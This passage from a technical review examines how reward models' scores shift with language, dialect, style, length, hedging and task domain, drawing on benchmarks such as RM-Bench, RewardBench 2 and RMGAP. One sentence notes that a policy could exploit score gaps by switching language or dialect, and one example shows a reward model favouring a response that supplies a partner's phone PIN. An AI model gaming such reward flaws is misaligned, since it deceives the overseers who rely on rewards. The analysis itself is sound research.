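The relationship also varied within languages. In all 23, URM-LLaMA-8B gave less probable responses lower scores in Chat-Hard and higher scores in Safety. If uncertainty alone raised scores, less probable responses would score higher in both categories. But different responses in one language can differ in quality, so part of this reversal could be impact.

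*Fairness or Fluency?* provides little evidence that judges score improbable text higher. When one of its judges chose between Chinese and English answers, it tended to prefer the more probable text, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between improbability and preference. It still favoured English when the two answers were equally probable.

### A dialect gap that changes sign with the task

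Dialects allow a tighter comparison. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) took 1,200 reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English and paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer, so a bad translation of the answer could not affect the result. Ten reward models scored the answers. A positive gap in the table means that an answer scored higher after the Standard American English prompt.

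| Task | Average score gap between dialects |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Yang reports that each of the ten reward models changed its dialect preference between tasks, but the published figures for each task pool all ten. Pooling also gives more weight to models whose scores vary more. The dialect effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

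Switching the prompt to African American English lowers the score by 0.43 points for algorithm answers and raises it by 0.14 for planning answers, a difference of 0.57 points. Statisticians call this an interaction between dialect and task, because the effect of dialect depends on the task. Algorithm answers may score higher or lower than planning answers for many reasons, including a different offset or a real difference in quality. These all cancel when one subtracts an answer's score after one version of the prompt from its score after the other, which leaves only the effect of dialect within that task.

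Unequal slopes alone could not produce this reversal. If the reward models treated African American English as a fixed loss of quality, a steeper slope for algorithms would make the penalty larger for that task, but no positive slope would turn it into a bonus for planning. So if the rewrites are equally faithful in every task, the rule that turns text into a score must differ between tasks in some other way. This result bears on whether a reward model measures the same thing across tasks, and it doesn't depend on judging how good an algorithm is compared with a plan.

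Averaging over tasks would hide most of the effect, because the mean of the four gaps is only 0.06. Two of the ten reward models had no significant dialect gap overall, which is consistent with gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

The penalty for algorithms doesn't seem to come from low scores for particular words. Yang also tested single words as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words and word fragments found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in the standard texts.

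The 23-language data show a similar interaction. The table gives the average Greek score minus the average English score in each category, on the study's standardised scale.

| | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four reward models | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | −0.13 | 0.79 | −0.48 | 1.15 |

The gap may be smaller in Reasoning partly because code changes little in translation, but that can't explain why the gap reverses for Skywork-Gemma-27B. The reversal also extends beyond Greek. Across all 23 languages, this model's average score rose with the log-likelihood measure in Safety (a rank correlation of 0.65) and fell with it in Reasoning (−0.66). Correcting the model's scores with one offset per language would therefore overcorrect some tasks and undercorrect others.

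The effect of language on accuracy can also depend on the subject. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that LLM judges lost less accuracy outside English on mathematics and engineering than on psychology, business and economics.

### Changing the response but not the prompt

A score gap between two versions of a response to the same prompt affects how the responses rank, and a policy could exploit it by switching language or dialect. Yang's two versions are different prompts, so a gap between them does not change which response to a given prompt ranks first.

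In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on the same content in mainstream and African American English. They removed the programming items from RewardBench and used rule-based software to rewrite the remaining 1,843 items in African American English. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored the mainstream English version of the response higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

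The researchers also measured pairwise accuracy, which was 4 points lower on average when both the prompt and the responses were in African American English. The drop was significant for 12 of the 17 reward models. An equal offset to both responses' scores cannot lower accuracy, so the drop must have another cause, such as a flatter slope, larger errors or a change in what the score measures. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but it scored the response that supplied a PIN higher when the text was rewritten in African American English.

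Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared changing a response's language with changing its content. They took responses to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and either translated them, but not the prompts, or altered the central cultural claim. In one example, they changed the response to describe Chinese people as valuing individualism instead of collectivism.

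Four of the five conventional reward models they tested reacted more strongly to surface changes, such as translation, than to the altered claim. Only the model that did best on their benchmark reacted more strongly to the claim. In a further test with ten translations of each response, the consistency of the scores varied with both the reward model and the language of the prompt, and two reward models favoured English.

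Zhang and colleagues treat the language of the response as a superficial feature that should not affect the score. But if someone asks a question in Chinese and cannot read Spanish, an answer in Spanish is worse for them, so a lower score may be correct.

It is less clear whether a reply should match the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect less desirable than one that used standard English. So when the prompt stays the same and only the dialect of the response changes, the investigator has to establish what users want before calling a score difference a fault.

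### Whether the versions are equally good

Even when both the prompt and the response are translated, the translations may differ in quality. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the M-RewardBench texts as professional human translations, but Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark relies on machine translation.

Clumsy translation should lower scores, so it probably doesn't explain why lower-resource languages scored higher. A translator might repair flaws in the original responses, which were the worse ones in their pairs. That would be consistent with English, the only untranslated language, having the lowest average. But it would not easily explain why Greek scored so much higher than Indonesian, since both were translated. Blind ratings by native speakers would help show whether translation quality explains the differences.

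The objection is stronger for rule-based dialect rewrites. Linguistics students who spoke African American English rated some of these rewrites 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored the mainstream responses higher than the dialect rewrites, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

They then repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. The reward models may therefore have penalised unnatural text more than the dialect itself. The test with human-written pairs is also imperfect, because most were tweets, which the researchers scored without a prompt.

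Yang used a text-embedding model to check that dialect versions kept the meaning of their standard English counterparts. The average similarity between tweets and their standard English rewrites was 0.92. But standard text in which a program had randomly replaced about 5% of the characters scored 0.956, so a high score does not rule out damage. Yang also did not run this check on the reasoning problems that produced the change of sign. If the rewrites made algorithm problems vaguer and planning problems clearer, the gap could reverse even if the reward models treated dialect the same way in both tasks.

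Comparing texts written separately in each language avoids translation, but the texts may then differ in quality. *CroCo* (2026) used a newer Skywork reward model to score answers that two language models had written in several languages. For each language model, the means and spreads of the scores were similar across languages. This does not show that the reward model treats languages equally, because the language models could have written worse answers in lower-resource languages while the reward model scored those languages more generously, and the two effects could cancel. More generous scoring of some languages would not harm the method in *CroCo*, which only needs the reward model to rank responses within a language.

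An offset for Greek or Ukrainian may arise because the reward model was trained on little text in that language, whereas chat, code and mathematics are all common in training data. The 43-point gap in acceptance rates therefore doesn't indicate how large a gap between chat and code would be. But pairwise accuracy would miss an offset between tasks for the same reason it misses one between languages.

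## What reward scores respond to in chat, code, maths and safety

The design of the dialect test can be used to study any feature of a prompt or response, even across tasks that share no content. A researcher can lengthen a chat reply and a code fix without changing their substance, then measure how much each score changes. If the extra length raises the chat score but not the code score, length is part of what the score measures in chat but not in code.

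That difference could be a fault in the measure, or it could be correct if a fuller explanation helps someone who wants advice but doesn't improve a working function.

### Deleting or changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that reward models often hardly need the question to score a maths solution, even though a response is good or bad only as an answer to some request. They tested four reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. Deleting the question changed the scores less than swapping in a different question or replacing the question's numbers with random ones. Cutting steps from the solution also changed the scores, most of all when only the final answer remained.

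The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table gives results, averaged over four sets of problems, for a small language model that wrote eight solutions per problem.

| What the reward model received | Accuracy, model trained on final answers | Accuracy, model trained on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
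| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and first half of solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question and solution | 24.0% | 23.2% |

When the reward model trained on final answers isn't given the question, it still provides 7.4 of the 10.4 points that selection adds, but it provides none when given the wrong question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence, not correctness. But when they replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, the scores changed a great deal, as they should have, because the solution was as coherent as before but no longer solved the problem. That result is hard to reconcile with a score that reflects only the solution's internal coherence. Deleting the question also removes less information than it seems to, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers it starts from, and a reader could often reconstruct the problem.

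The results cover only mathematics, and only reward models trained for correctness. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, offer a measure that would apply in any domain. They split the difference between two responses' scores into two parts:

score gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap.

The prompt-free gap is the difference between two responses' reward scores when the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap is the change in that difference once the prompt is known. Suppose a long explanation of the tides has a prompt-free lead of 1.5 points over a one-sentence explanation. If the user asked for one sentence, the prompt-related gap has to be below −1.5 for the short answer to score higher.

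In ordinary preference training, a reward model can succeed by widening only the prompt-free gap. This is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt. Mao and colleagues prioritise training pairs where this gap is small. They tested the method on data in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and on data with adversarial prompts. They report that the resulting preferences generalised better than those from ordinary training.

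A large prompt-free gap can be appropriate. Code that does not compile is bad under almost any prompt, while whether a refusal is good depends on what the user wanted. A sound reward model would therefore rely on the prompt more in safety than in code. Measuring the split separately in each domain would show whether a given model does this.

### Style against correctness in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence across domains, using a benchmark that varies both correctness and style. In one example, a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

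The benchmark has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which are grouped into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
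| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct response has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, the same style in Normal ones, and a less elaborate style in Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports results by domain for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs. It divides safety into harmful prompts, which the response should refuse, and prompts that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The last two columns show the fall from Easy to Hard, first in percentage points and then in the log-odds of a correct ranking.

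| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 60.6 | 3.1 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 43.9 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 67.3 | 3.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 21.4 | 2.2 |

In chat, code and mathematics, the reward model usually scores the wrong answer higher than the right one when the wrong answer is more elaborate. In code, its accuracy is close to chance even when both answers are written in the same style.

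The same preference for style can lower accuracy by different amounts in different domains, so percentage points are a poor measure of how much style counts. Suppose an elaborate style adds 2 points to the score in every domain. A plain refusal that leads by 4 points on content still outscores an elaborate harmful response, but a plain correct proof that leads by only 1 point scores below an elaborate wrong one, so accuracy collapses only in mathematics. Converting accuracies to log-odds partly corrects for this. On that scale, the largest fall is less than three times the smallest, compared with about thirty times in percentage points. The correction assumes that score gaps have a similar spread in every domain, which cannot be checked from the published accuracies.

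Liu and colleagues also built the pairs differently across domains. They inserted factual errors into chat answers, sampled code and mathematics solutions until they had a right and a wrong one, and paired refusals with compliant responses for safety. Style also changes much more in some domains than in others. The correct answer grows from 40 tokens in its concise form to 423 in its most elaborate in chat, but only from 503 to 664 in code. Code's smaller fall thus came from a much smaller change in length, and its scores may be at least as sensitive to style as those for chat.

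Wang and colleagues' retraining of the model is better evidence that the domains differ. They reweighted the training pairs to weaken the effect of style, and the new weights mostly counteracted the effect of length. In chat the style effect disappeared, with accuracy at 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. In code almost nothing changed, with accuracy at 73.2% on Easy and 29.4% on Hard. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each domain and the largest target for code, raised Hard accuracy in code by only 2.1 points, which is within the noise.

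So elaborate wrong answers seem to score well in code for a different reason than in chat. Or the training data may contain too few pairs relevant to code for any reweighting to matter.

### Length, hedging and agreement

RM-Bench changes length and formatting together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) examines five features separately by sorting RewardBench pairs by whether the better response has more or less of each. The reward model FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, another reward model, ranked 89.9% and 89.3% correctly. When the better response had fewer exclamation marks, accuracy was 20 points lower for FsfairX and 9 points lower for GRM than when it had more.

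These comparisons pool all domains and use unedited responses, so FsfairX's gap may be partly because the pairs with a shorter winner come from harder categories. Pooled figures can also hide the effect of a correction. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing method that estimates the part of each score that length predicts and subtracts it. This replaced FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, but its overall accuracy on RM-Bench stayed at 71.3%, because its Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% while its Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%.

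Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar reversal in released models. They took correct solutions to grade-school maths problems, had a language model rewrite them at more than twice the length, and compared both versions with an incorrect solution. An older reward model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four newer models did better with concise solutions, choosing the correct one 75% to 85% of the time when it was concise and 56% to 71% when it was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for length.

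Yet the same four models tended to give longer responses higher scores across the domains of RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. A correlation across a whole benchmark also reflects differences between prompts, since some prompts may attract both longer responses and higher scores. When Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation across all five models was only 0.10 for general requests and 0.08 for mathematics. The apparent contrast between domains may therefore be due more to differences between prompts than to models penalising length in mathematics and rewarding it elsewhere.

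Tasks differ more clearly in how hedging and agreement with the user affect scores. In one test, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer with the same answer prefixed by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The table compares the results for mathematics with those for a set of factual questions.

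| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer: mathematics, facts | Sides with the user's wrong answer: mathematics, facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7%, 31.2% | 86.9%, 58.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8%, 6.0% | 59.6%, 33.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3%, 23.9% | 25.2%, 19.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 26.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7%, 8.3% | 51.0%, 11.7% |

All five models penalise hedging and side with a mistaken user more often in mathematics. The results on agreement have the same weakness as the RM-Bench percentages. A reward model may add the same bonus for agreement in both tasks but favour the right answer by a smaller margin in mathematics, where the responses in this test state an answer with no working. The bonus would then reverse more correct rankings.

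That explanation cannot account for the hedging results, because both versions give the same answer, so there is no lead to overturn. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, hedging a wrong answer usually lowers the score in mathematics but raises it for factual questions. As with dialect, a difference in slope alone would not change the sign of the effect.

The order in which the user lists possible answers can also affect reward scores. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer from first to last in the sentence listing the options, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by 24.3 points in mathematics and by no more than 3.1 points on three other sets of questions.

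### What the network represents and memorises

Changing the input shows what affects the score, but not which qualities the network has learned to recognise. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test for these qualities in *Probing Preference Representations*, using a benchmark called MRMBench. They freeze a reward model, take the internal representation from which it computes its score, and train a simple classifier to predict human labels from it. The labels cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

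No reward model ranked near the top on all six dimensions. For example, with two labels per dimension, the classifier for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was 90.9% accurate on harmlessness and 72.6% on correctness, while the classifier for RM-Mistral-7B was 67.3% and 74.5% accurate. If safety scores depend mostly on harmlessness and mathematics scores on correctness, these two models could differ more in safety than in mathematics.

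A network can represent a quality such as verbosity without using it, because the weights that turn the representation into a score may cancel out the direction that encodes it. A classifier that detects verbosity in the representation therefore doesn't show that verbosity raises or lowers the score.

Huo and colleagues also try to identify which dimensions a score relies on for a given prompt. They group labelled examples into clusters and measure how close a new response's representation is to each one. Responses to "How to make a pipe bomb?" were close to the harmlessness clusters, while some other responses were far from every cluster. The researchers interpret closeness to a cluster as a sign that the score relies on that cluster's dimension, which would mean that the basis of the score varies with the prompt.

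A simpler explanation is that a response about bombs may lie near the harmlessness clusters because of its subject, since the harmlessness examples come from a safety dataset and the other five sets from a general one. The distances were still useful in training, where a policy trained without the responses far from every cluster had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training. This suggests that scores are less reliable for unfamiliar responses, but not that closeness shows why a response got its score. To find out what a score depends on, one could remove the direction for a quality from the representation and measure how much scores change in each domain. Fein and colleagues do this for length and hedging, but their aim is to correct the scores rather than compare domains.

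Reward models may also pick up features that happen to predict preferences in one dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same human preference data, so that 20 runs included each pair and 5 left it out. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability of ranking it correctly in the runs that included it, minus the average in the runs that did not. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.60 would give a difference of 0.35.

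The reward models tended to memorise pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, although these should be the easiest to judge from general principles. In a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the best predictor of memorisation was which models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned to favour certain models' styles, and memorised pairs in which people preferred the response from a usually less popular model. In a second dataset, they memorised preferences from people recruited in a later wave.

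Verhoeven and colleagues studied conversations and did not compare task domains. However, developers often assemble chat, code and safety data from different sources, and each source can have its own shortcuts. In the study, one shortcut was compliance. The reward models ranked pairs much more easily, including unseen pairs, when the preferred response complied with the request and the other did not. A model that has learned to favour compliance from ordinary conversation will tend to make mistakes on requests that should be refused.

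### A faulty cue or a sound one

The order in which a user lists answers does not affect their quality, so a reward model whose mathematics scores depend on that order is wrong. The effect of length is harder to judge. In chat, RM-Bench's Hard comparisons can set a correct answer of about 40 tokens against a far longer one that contains a factual error, and some readers would learn more from the longer one. In mathematics the longer solution reaches the wrong result, so the 21.4% accuracy there is better evidence of a fault than the 29.9% in chat.

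In the safety domain, length can be a useful cue. When a prompt only sounds harmful, the correct response is to answer it, and an answer is usually longer than a refusal. After Wang and colleagues reweighted their data against style, Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. The new weights had greatly reduced the influence of these pairs, and restoring it before retraining shrank the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3. Part of the apparent preference for length was therefore a justified preference for answering harmless questions.

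Separating the two readings in general requires measuring how much a feature improves the response as well as how much it raises the score. One design takes responses in each domain and separately corrects an error without altering the style and adds detail without altering the correctness. Qualified people then rate every version without seeing the scores. The correction shows how much the score rises per rating point of real improvement. Multiplying that figure by the rating gain from the added detail gives the score rise warranted by the detail. The numbers below are invented.

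| | Chat | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in score per rating point, from correcting errors | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rise in rating from added detail | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rise in score that the better rating justifies | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Actual rise in score from added detail | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unjustified rise | 0.5 | 0 |

Here the reward score rises more with added detail in chat than in code. Readers also value detail slightly more in chat, but not enough to justify the whole rise. Half a point of it is unjustified, while the smaller rise in code fully matches what readers value.

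With this design, raters can apply different standards to chat and code. If the people rating code used a scale with units half as large, the rise in score per rating point would halve and the rise in rating would double, so their product would stay the same. But the design only works if the raters don't share the reward model's bias. If people overrate long replies merely because they are long, their ratings will make an unwarranted rise in score look justified. Investigators could then measure an outcome instead, such as whether a reader can follow the advice or a programmer can find the next bug.

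An easier test is to change the prompt. An investigator can score the same two answers, one short and one long, after a prompt that asks for a thorough explanation and again after one that asks for a single sentence. If the reward model scores the long answer higher because the detail is useful, it should score the short answer higher when the user asks for brevity. If the long answer keeps most of its lead, the model is rewarding length regardless of the request. The test needs no raters, because the instruction determines which answer is better, and it can be run separately in chat, code and mathematics. RM-Bench cannot provide this evidence, because it varies the style of the responses but not the prompt.

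## Scores against correct answers and human ratings in each domain

Editing prompts and responses isolates one influence on the score at a time. A broader check compares scores on unedited text with an outside criterion, such as a person's choice, a known answer or a user's success at a task. If a reward score means the same thing in every domain, a one-point lead should be equally strong evidence of a better response in each.

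### Regressing human choices on score gaps

Suppose an investigator collects pairs of responses to chat and code prompts, puts each pair in random order and asks people which response is better. A logistic regression then relates their choices to the reward scores:

log-odds that people choose the first response = k × gap + d × gap × domain,

where gap is the first response's score minus the second's, and domain is 0 for chat and 1 for code. The coefficient on the gap is k in chat and k + d in code. If the scores matched human choices exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, k would be 1 and d would be 0. The figures below are invented.

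| Lead in reward score | Chat: people who choose the leader | Code: people who choose the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 62% |
| 2 points | 88% | 73% |
| Log-odds per point | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Here d is −0.5, and a two-point lead in code predicts the same human choices as a one-point lead in chat. If quality is measured by how reliably people choose the better response, the lower coefficient in code means a steeper slope, with each unit of quality adding twice as many points as in chat. Halving the code scores would correct this. The regression provides no evidence about offsets because they cancel within each pair.

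Noise in the scores can also lower a coefficient. If half the variance in the score gaps for code is error, the coefficient for code roughly halves, even if the true slope is the same as in chat. When many judges rate each pair, researchers can reverse the regression and predict the score gap from the log-odds of the human vote. Errors in the scores then make the estimate less precise but no longer lower the coefficient.

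Even when the coefficients are equal, the score can rise by different amounts for the same difference in quality, because human agreement also depends on how noisy the judgments are. In the earlier example of mathematics and creative writing, both coefficients are 1 because both fitted gaps reproduce the judges' choices, and this holds even if the solutions differ in quality as much as the stories do.

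The way developers build training pairs can also change the slope. A common method draws N responses to a prompt and labels the best one as chosen. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the reward function that fits such data best when the rejected response is drawn separately. Write F(A) for the share of the language model's responses that are no better than A. When there are many possible responses, their result implies that the score gap between A and B is approximately

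(N − 1) × ln(F(A) / F(B)).

For responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles, the gap is 2.1 points with N = 4 and 10.4 points with N = 16. A developer who drew four candidates per chat prompt and sixteen per code prompt would create a fivefold difference in slope that the regression would detect, even if people's preference between A and B was equally strong in both domains.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of the regression without the domain term. They trained reward models on users' reactions in chat logs instead of on preference pairs. To check calibration, they fitted a logistic curve to the score gaps on half of RM-Bench's Normal comparisons, in which both responses have the same style, and tested it on the other half. The predicted chance of a correct ranking differed from the actual rate by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM.

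One curve for all domains can hide differences between them. Suppose the response scored one point higher wins 83% of the time in chat and 63% in code. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, the pooled rate of 73% will look perfectly calibrated. Fitting a separate coefficient for each domain would show the difference. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models’ Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reported that accuracy and calibration also changed on unfamiliar data, and that unfamiliar responses had a larger effect than unfamiliar prompts.

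The regression also requires the investigator to define the domains in advance, and the important boundary may not be the one between chat and code. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis introduced Bradley–Terry trees in 2011 to search the data for boundaries. The method fits one model to all the comparisons, tests whether the parameters are stable across each known characteristic of the judges, splits the data where they are least stable, and repeats the process within each part. An investigator could apply the same procedure to the coefficient on the score gap, using characteristics of the prompt instead of the judge. The tree might split Python from SQL, or short prompts from long ones, before it split code from chat.

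### Why lower accuracy may only mean harder pairs

Most published comparisons between domains report accuracy instead of a coefficient. In the linear model with normally distributed errors, pairwise accuracy is

Φ(slope × quality gap / spread of the errors in the score gap),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in accuracy can come from any of the three quantities, and only the slope and the errors belong to the reward model.

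| Case | Slope | Quality gap | Spread of errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% |
| Mathematics, same rule but closer pairs | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% |
| Mathematics, flatter slope and smaller errors | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 98% |

In the second row, accuracy falls by 29 percentage points although the reward model follows the same rule as in chat. In the third, accuracy is unchanged although each unit of quality adds half as many points to the score. An investigator therefore cannot use accuracy to establish or rule out invariance without also knowing how far apart the responses are in quality.

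Scores on *RewardBench 2* differ widely between domains. Apart from the Ties subset, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%. The table shows four of the leading evaluators in the benchmark's 2025 results. The first three are trained reward models, and the fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is an LLM judge.

| Evaluator | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
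|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| PGRM | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

The Skywork model is 32 points more accurate on Focus than on precise instructions, but the wrong answers in these domains were made very differently. For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote the prompt, so the wrong responses answer a different question. For precise instructions, the wrong responses break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". A reply that breaks this rule with a single word may be nearly as good as one that follows it, which would make the pair hard for any reward model to rank.

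Gemini scores 12 points higher than the Skywork model in mathematics and 18 points lower on Focus. The 12-point difference is well beyond the sampling uncertainty, even with only 183 prompts in the mathematics subset. Difficulty alone cannot explain the reversal, because if a single skill determined success in both domains, the same evaluator would lead in both, however hard the pairs were. So at least one of the two must judge some qualities better than others. The reversal does not show whether either evaluator's scale changes between domains.

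The Ties subset comes closer to testing the scale because it uses how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Its 102 prompts each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The result depends on both whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

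If a reward model gives the correct answers red and green 5 and 3 points and the wrong answer brown 2, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is larger than the gap between green and brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from green to red than from brown to green. Ties tests whether equally good answers to one prompt get similar scores relative to the gap between right and wrong. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, would not change the result, so Ties can't show whether scores in different domains share an offset or a slope.

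Low accuracy may partly reflect hard pairs, and running a specialised evaluator on the same pairs is one way to judge how much. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) did this with hard translation pairs from M-RewardBench. CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B. At least some of the large models' errors were therefore avoidable. CometKiwi did worse than both models on Chinese-to-English pairs, scoring 59% compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 76% for Aya Expanse 32B.

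Gehrmann also compared how well evaluators judge whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained on human judgments from the same dataset had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for prompted language models. The trained metric may have scored higher partly because it learned the annotators' habits. Two of the prompted models, both reasoning models, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed on 73%, which suggests that the two models relied on similar cues. Both comparisons mainly involve LLM judges, so they show how to separate difficulty from error but don't measure either for ordinary reward models.

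### The same responses under different requests

A benchmark can remove some differences in difficulty by making each response correct for one prompt and wrong for others. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

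A reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt would put the four responses in the same order every time. It would rank exactly half the pairs correctly and choose the best of four 25% of the time, whatever features it rewarded. Accuracy above these levels must therefore come from the part of the score that depends on the prompt. The table gives pairwise accuracy for two trained reward models and one language model prompted to act as a verifier.

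| Evaluator | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 69.7% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as verifier | 70.9% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 67.9% |

The best of the 24 evaluators averaged 69.97% accuracy on pairs, and none averaged more than 49.27% when choosing the best of four responses. Scalar reward models did worst in reasoning and generative ones did worst in writing, so how the domains rank by accuracy depends partly on the evaluator. But accuracy may still be lower in reasoning because the paired responses are more alike, since two correct proofs probably differ less in style than two letters do.

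The results also depend on how each benchmark defines a domain. In Safety, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chooses the best of four responses 94.0% of the time on *RewardBench 2* and 53.4% on *RMGAP*. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a response complies or refuses as it should. *RMGAP* leaves out refusals and uses only harmless prompts, so the reward model has to match a style. A comparison of the model's accuracy in safety and mathematics would therefore come out differently depending on the benchmark.

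Language models wrote *RMGAP*'s prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks, while people inspected a random 20% of the sets. The criterion is therefore how well a response fits a requested style, largely as judged by language models. A reward model could score badly on *RMGAP* and still recognise a wrong proof.

### Right answers that score below wrong ones

Whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on taste. Pukdee and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and checked the final answers. The reward scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially, and some correct solutions scored lower than incorrect solutions to the same problem.

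The test set paired a random correct solution to each problem with the highest-scoring incorrect one, and included only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least two points higher. The reward model therefore ranked every pair correctly, but the scores of correct and incorrect solutions still overlapped heavily.

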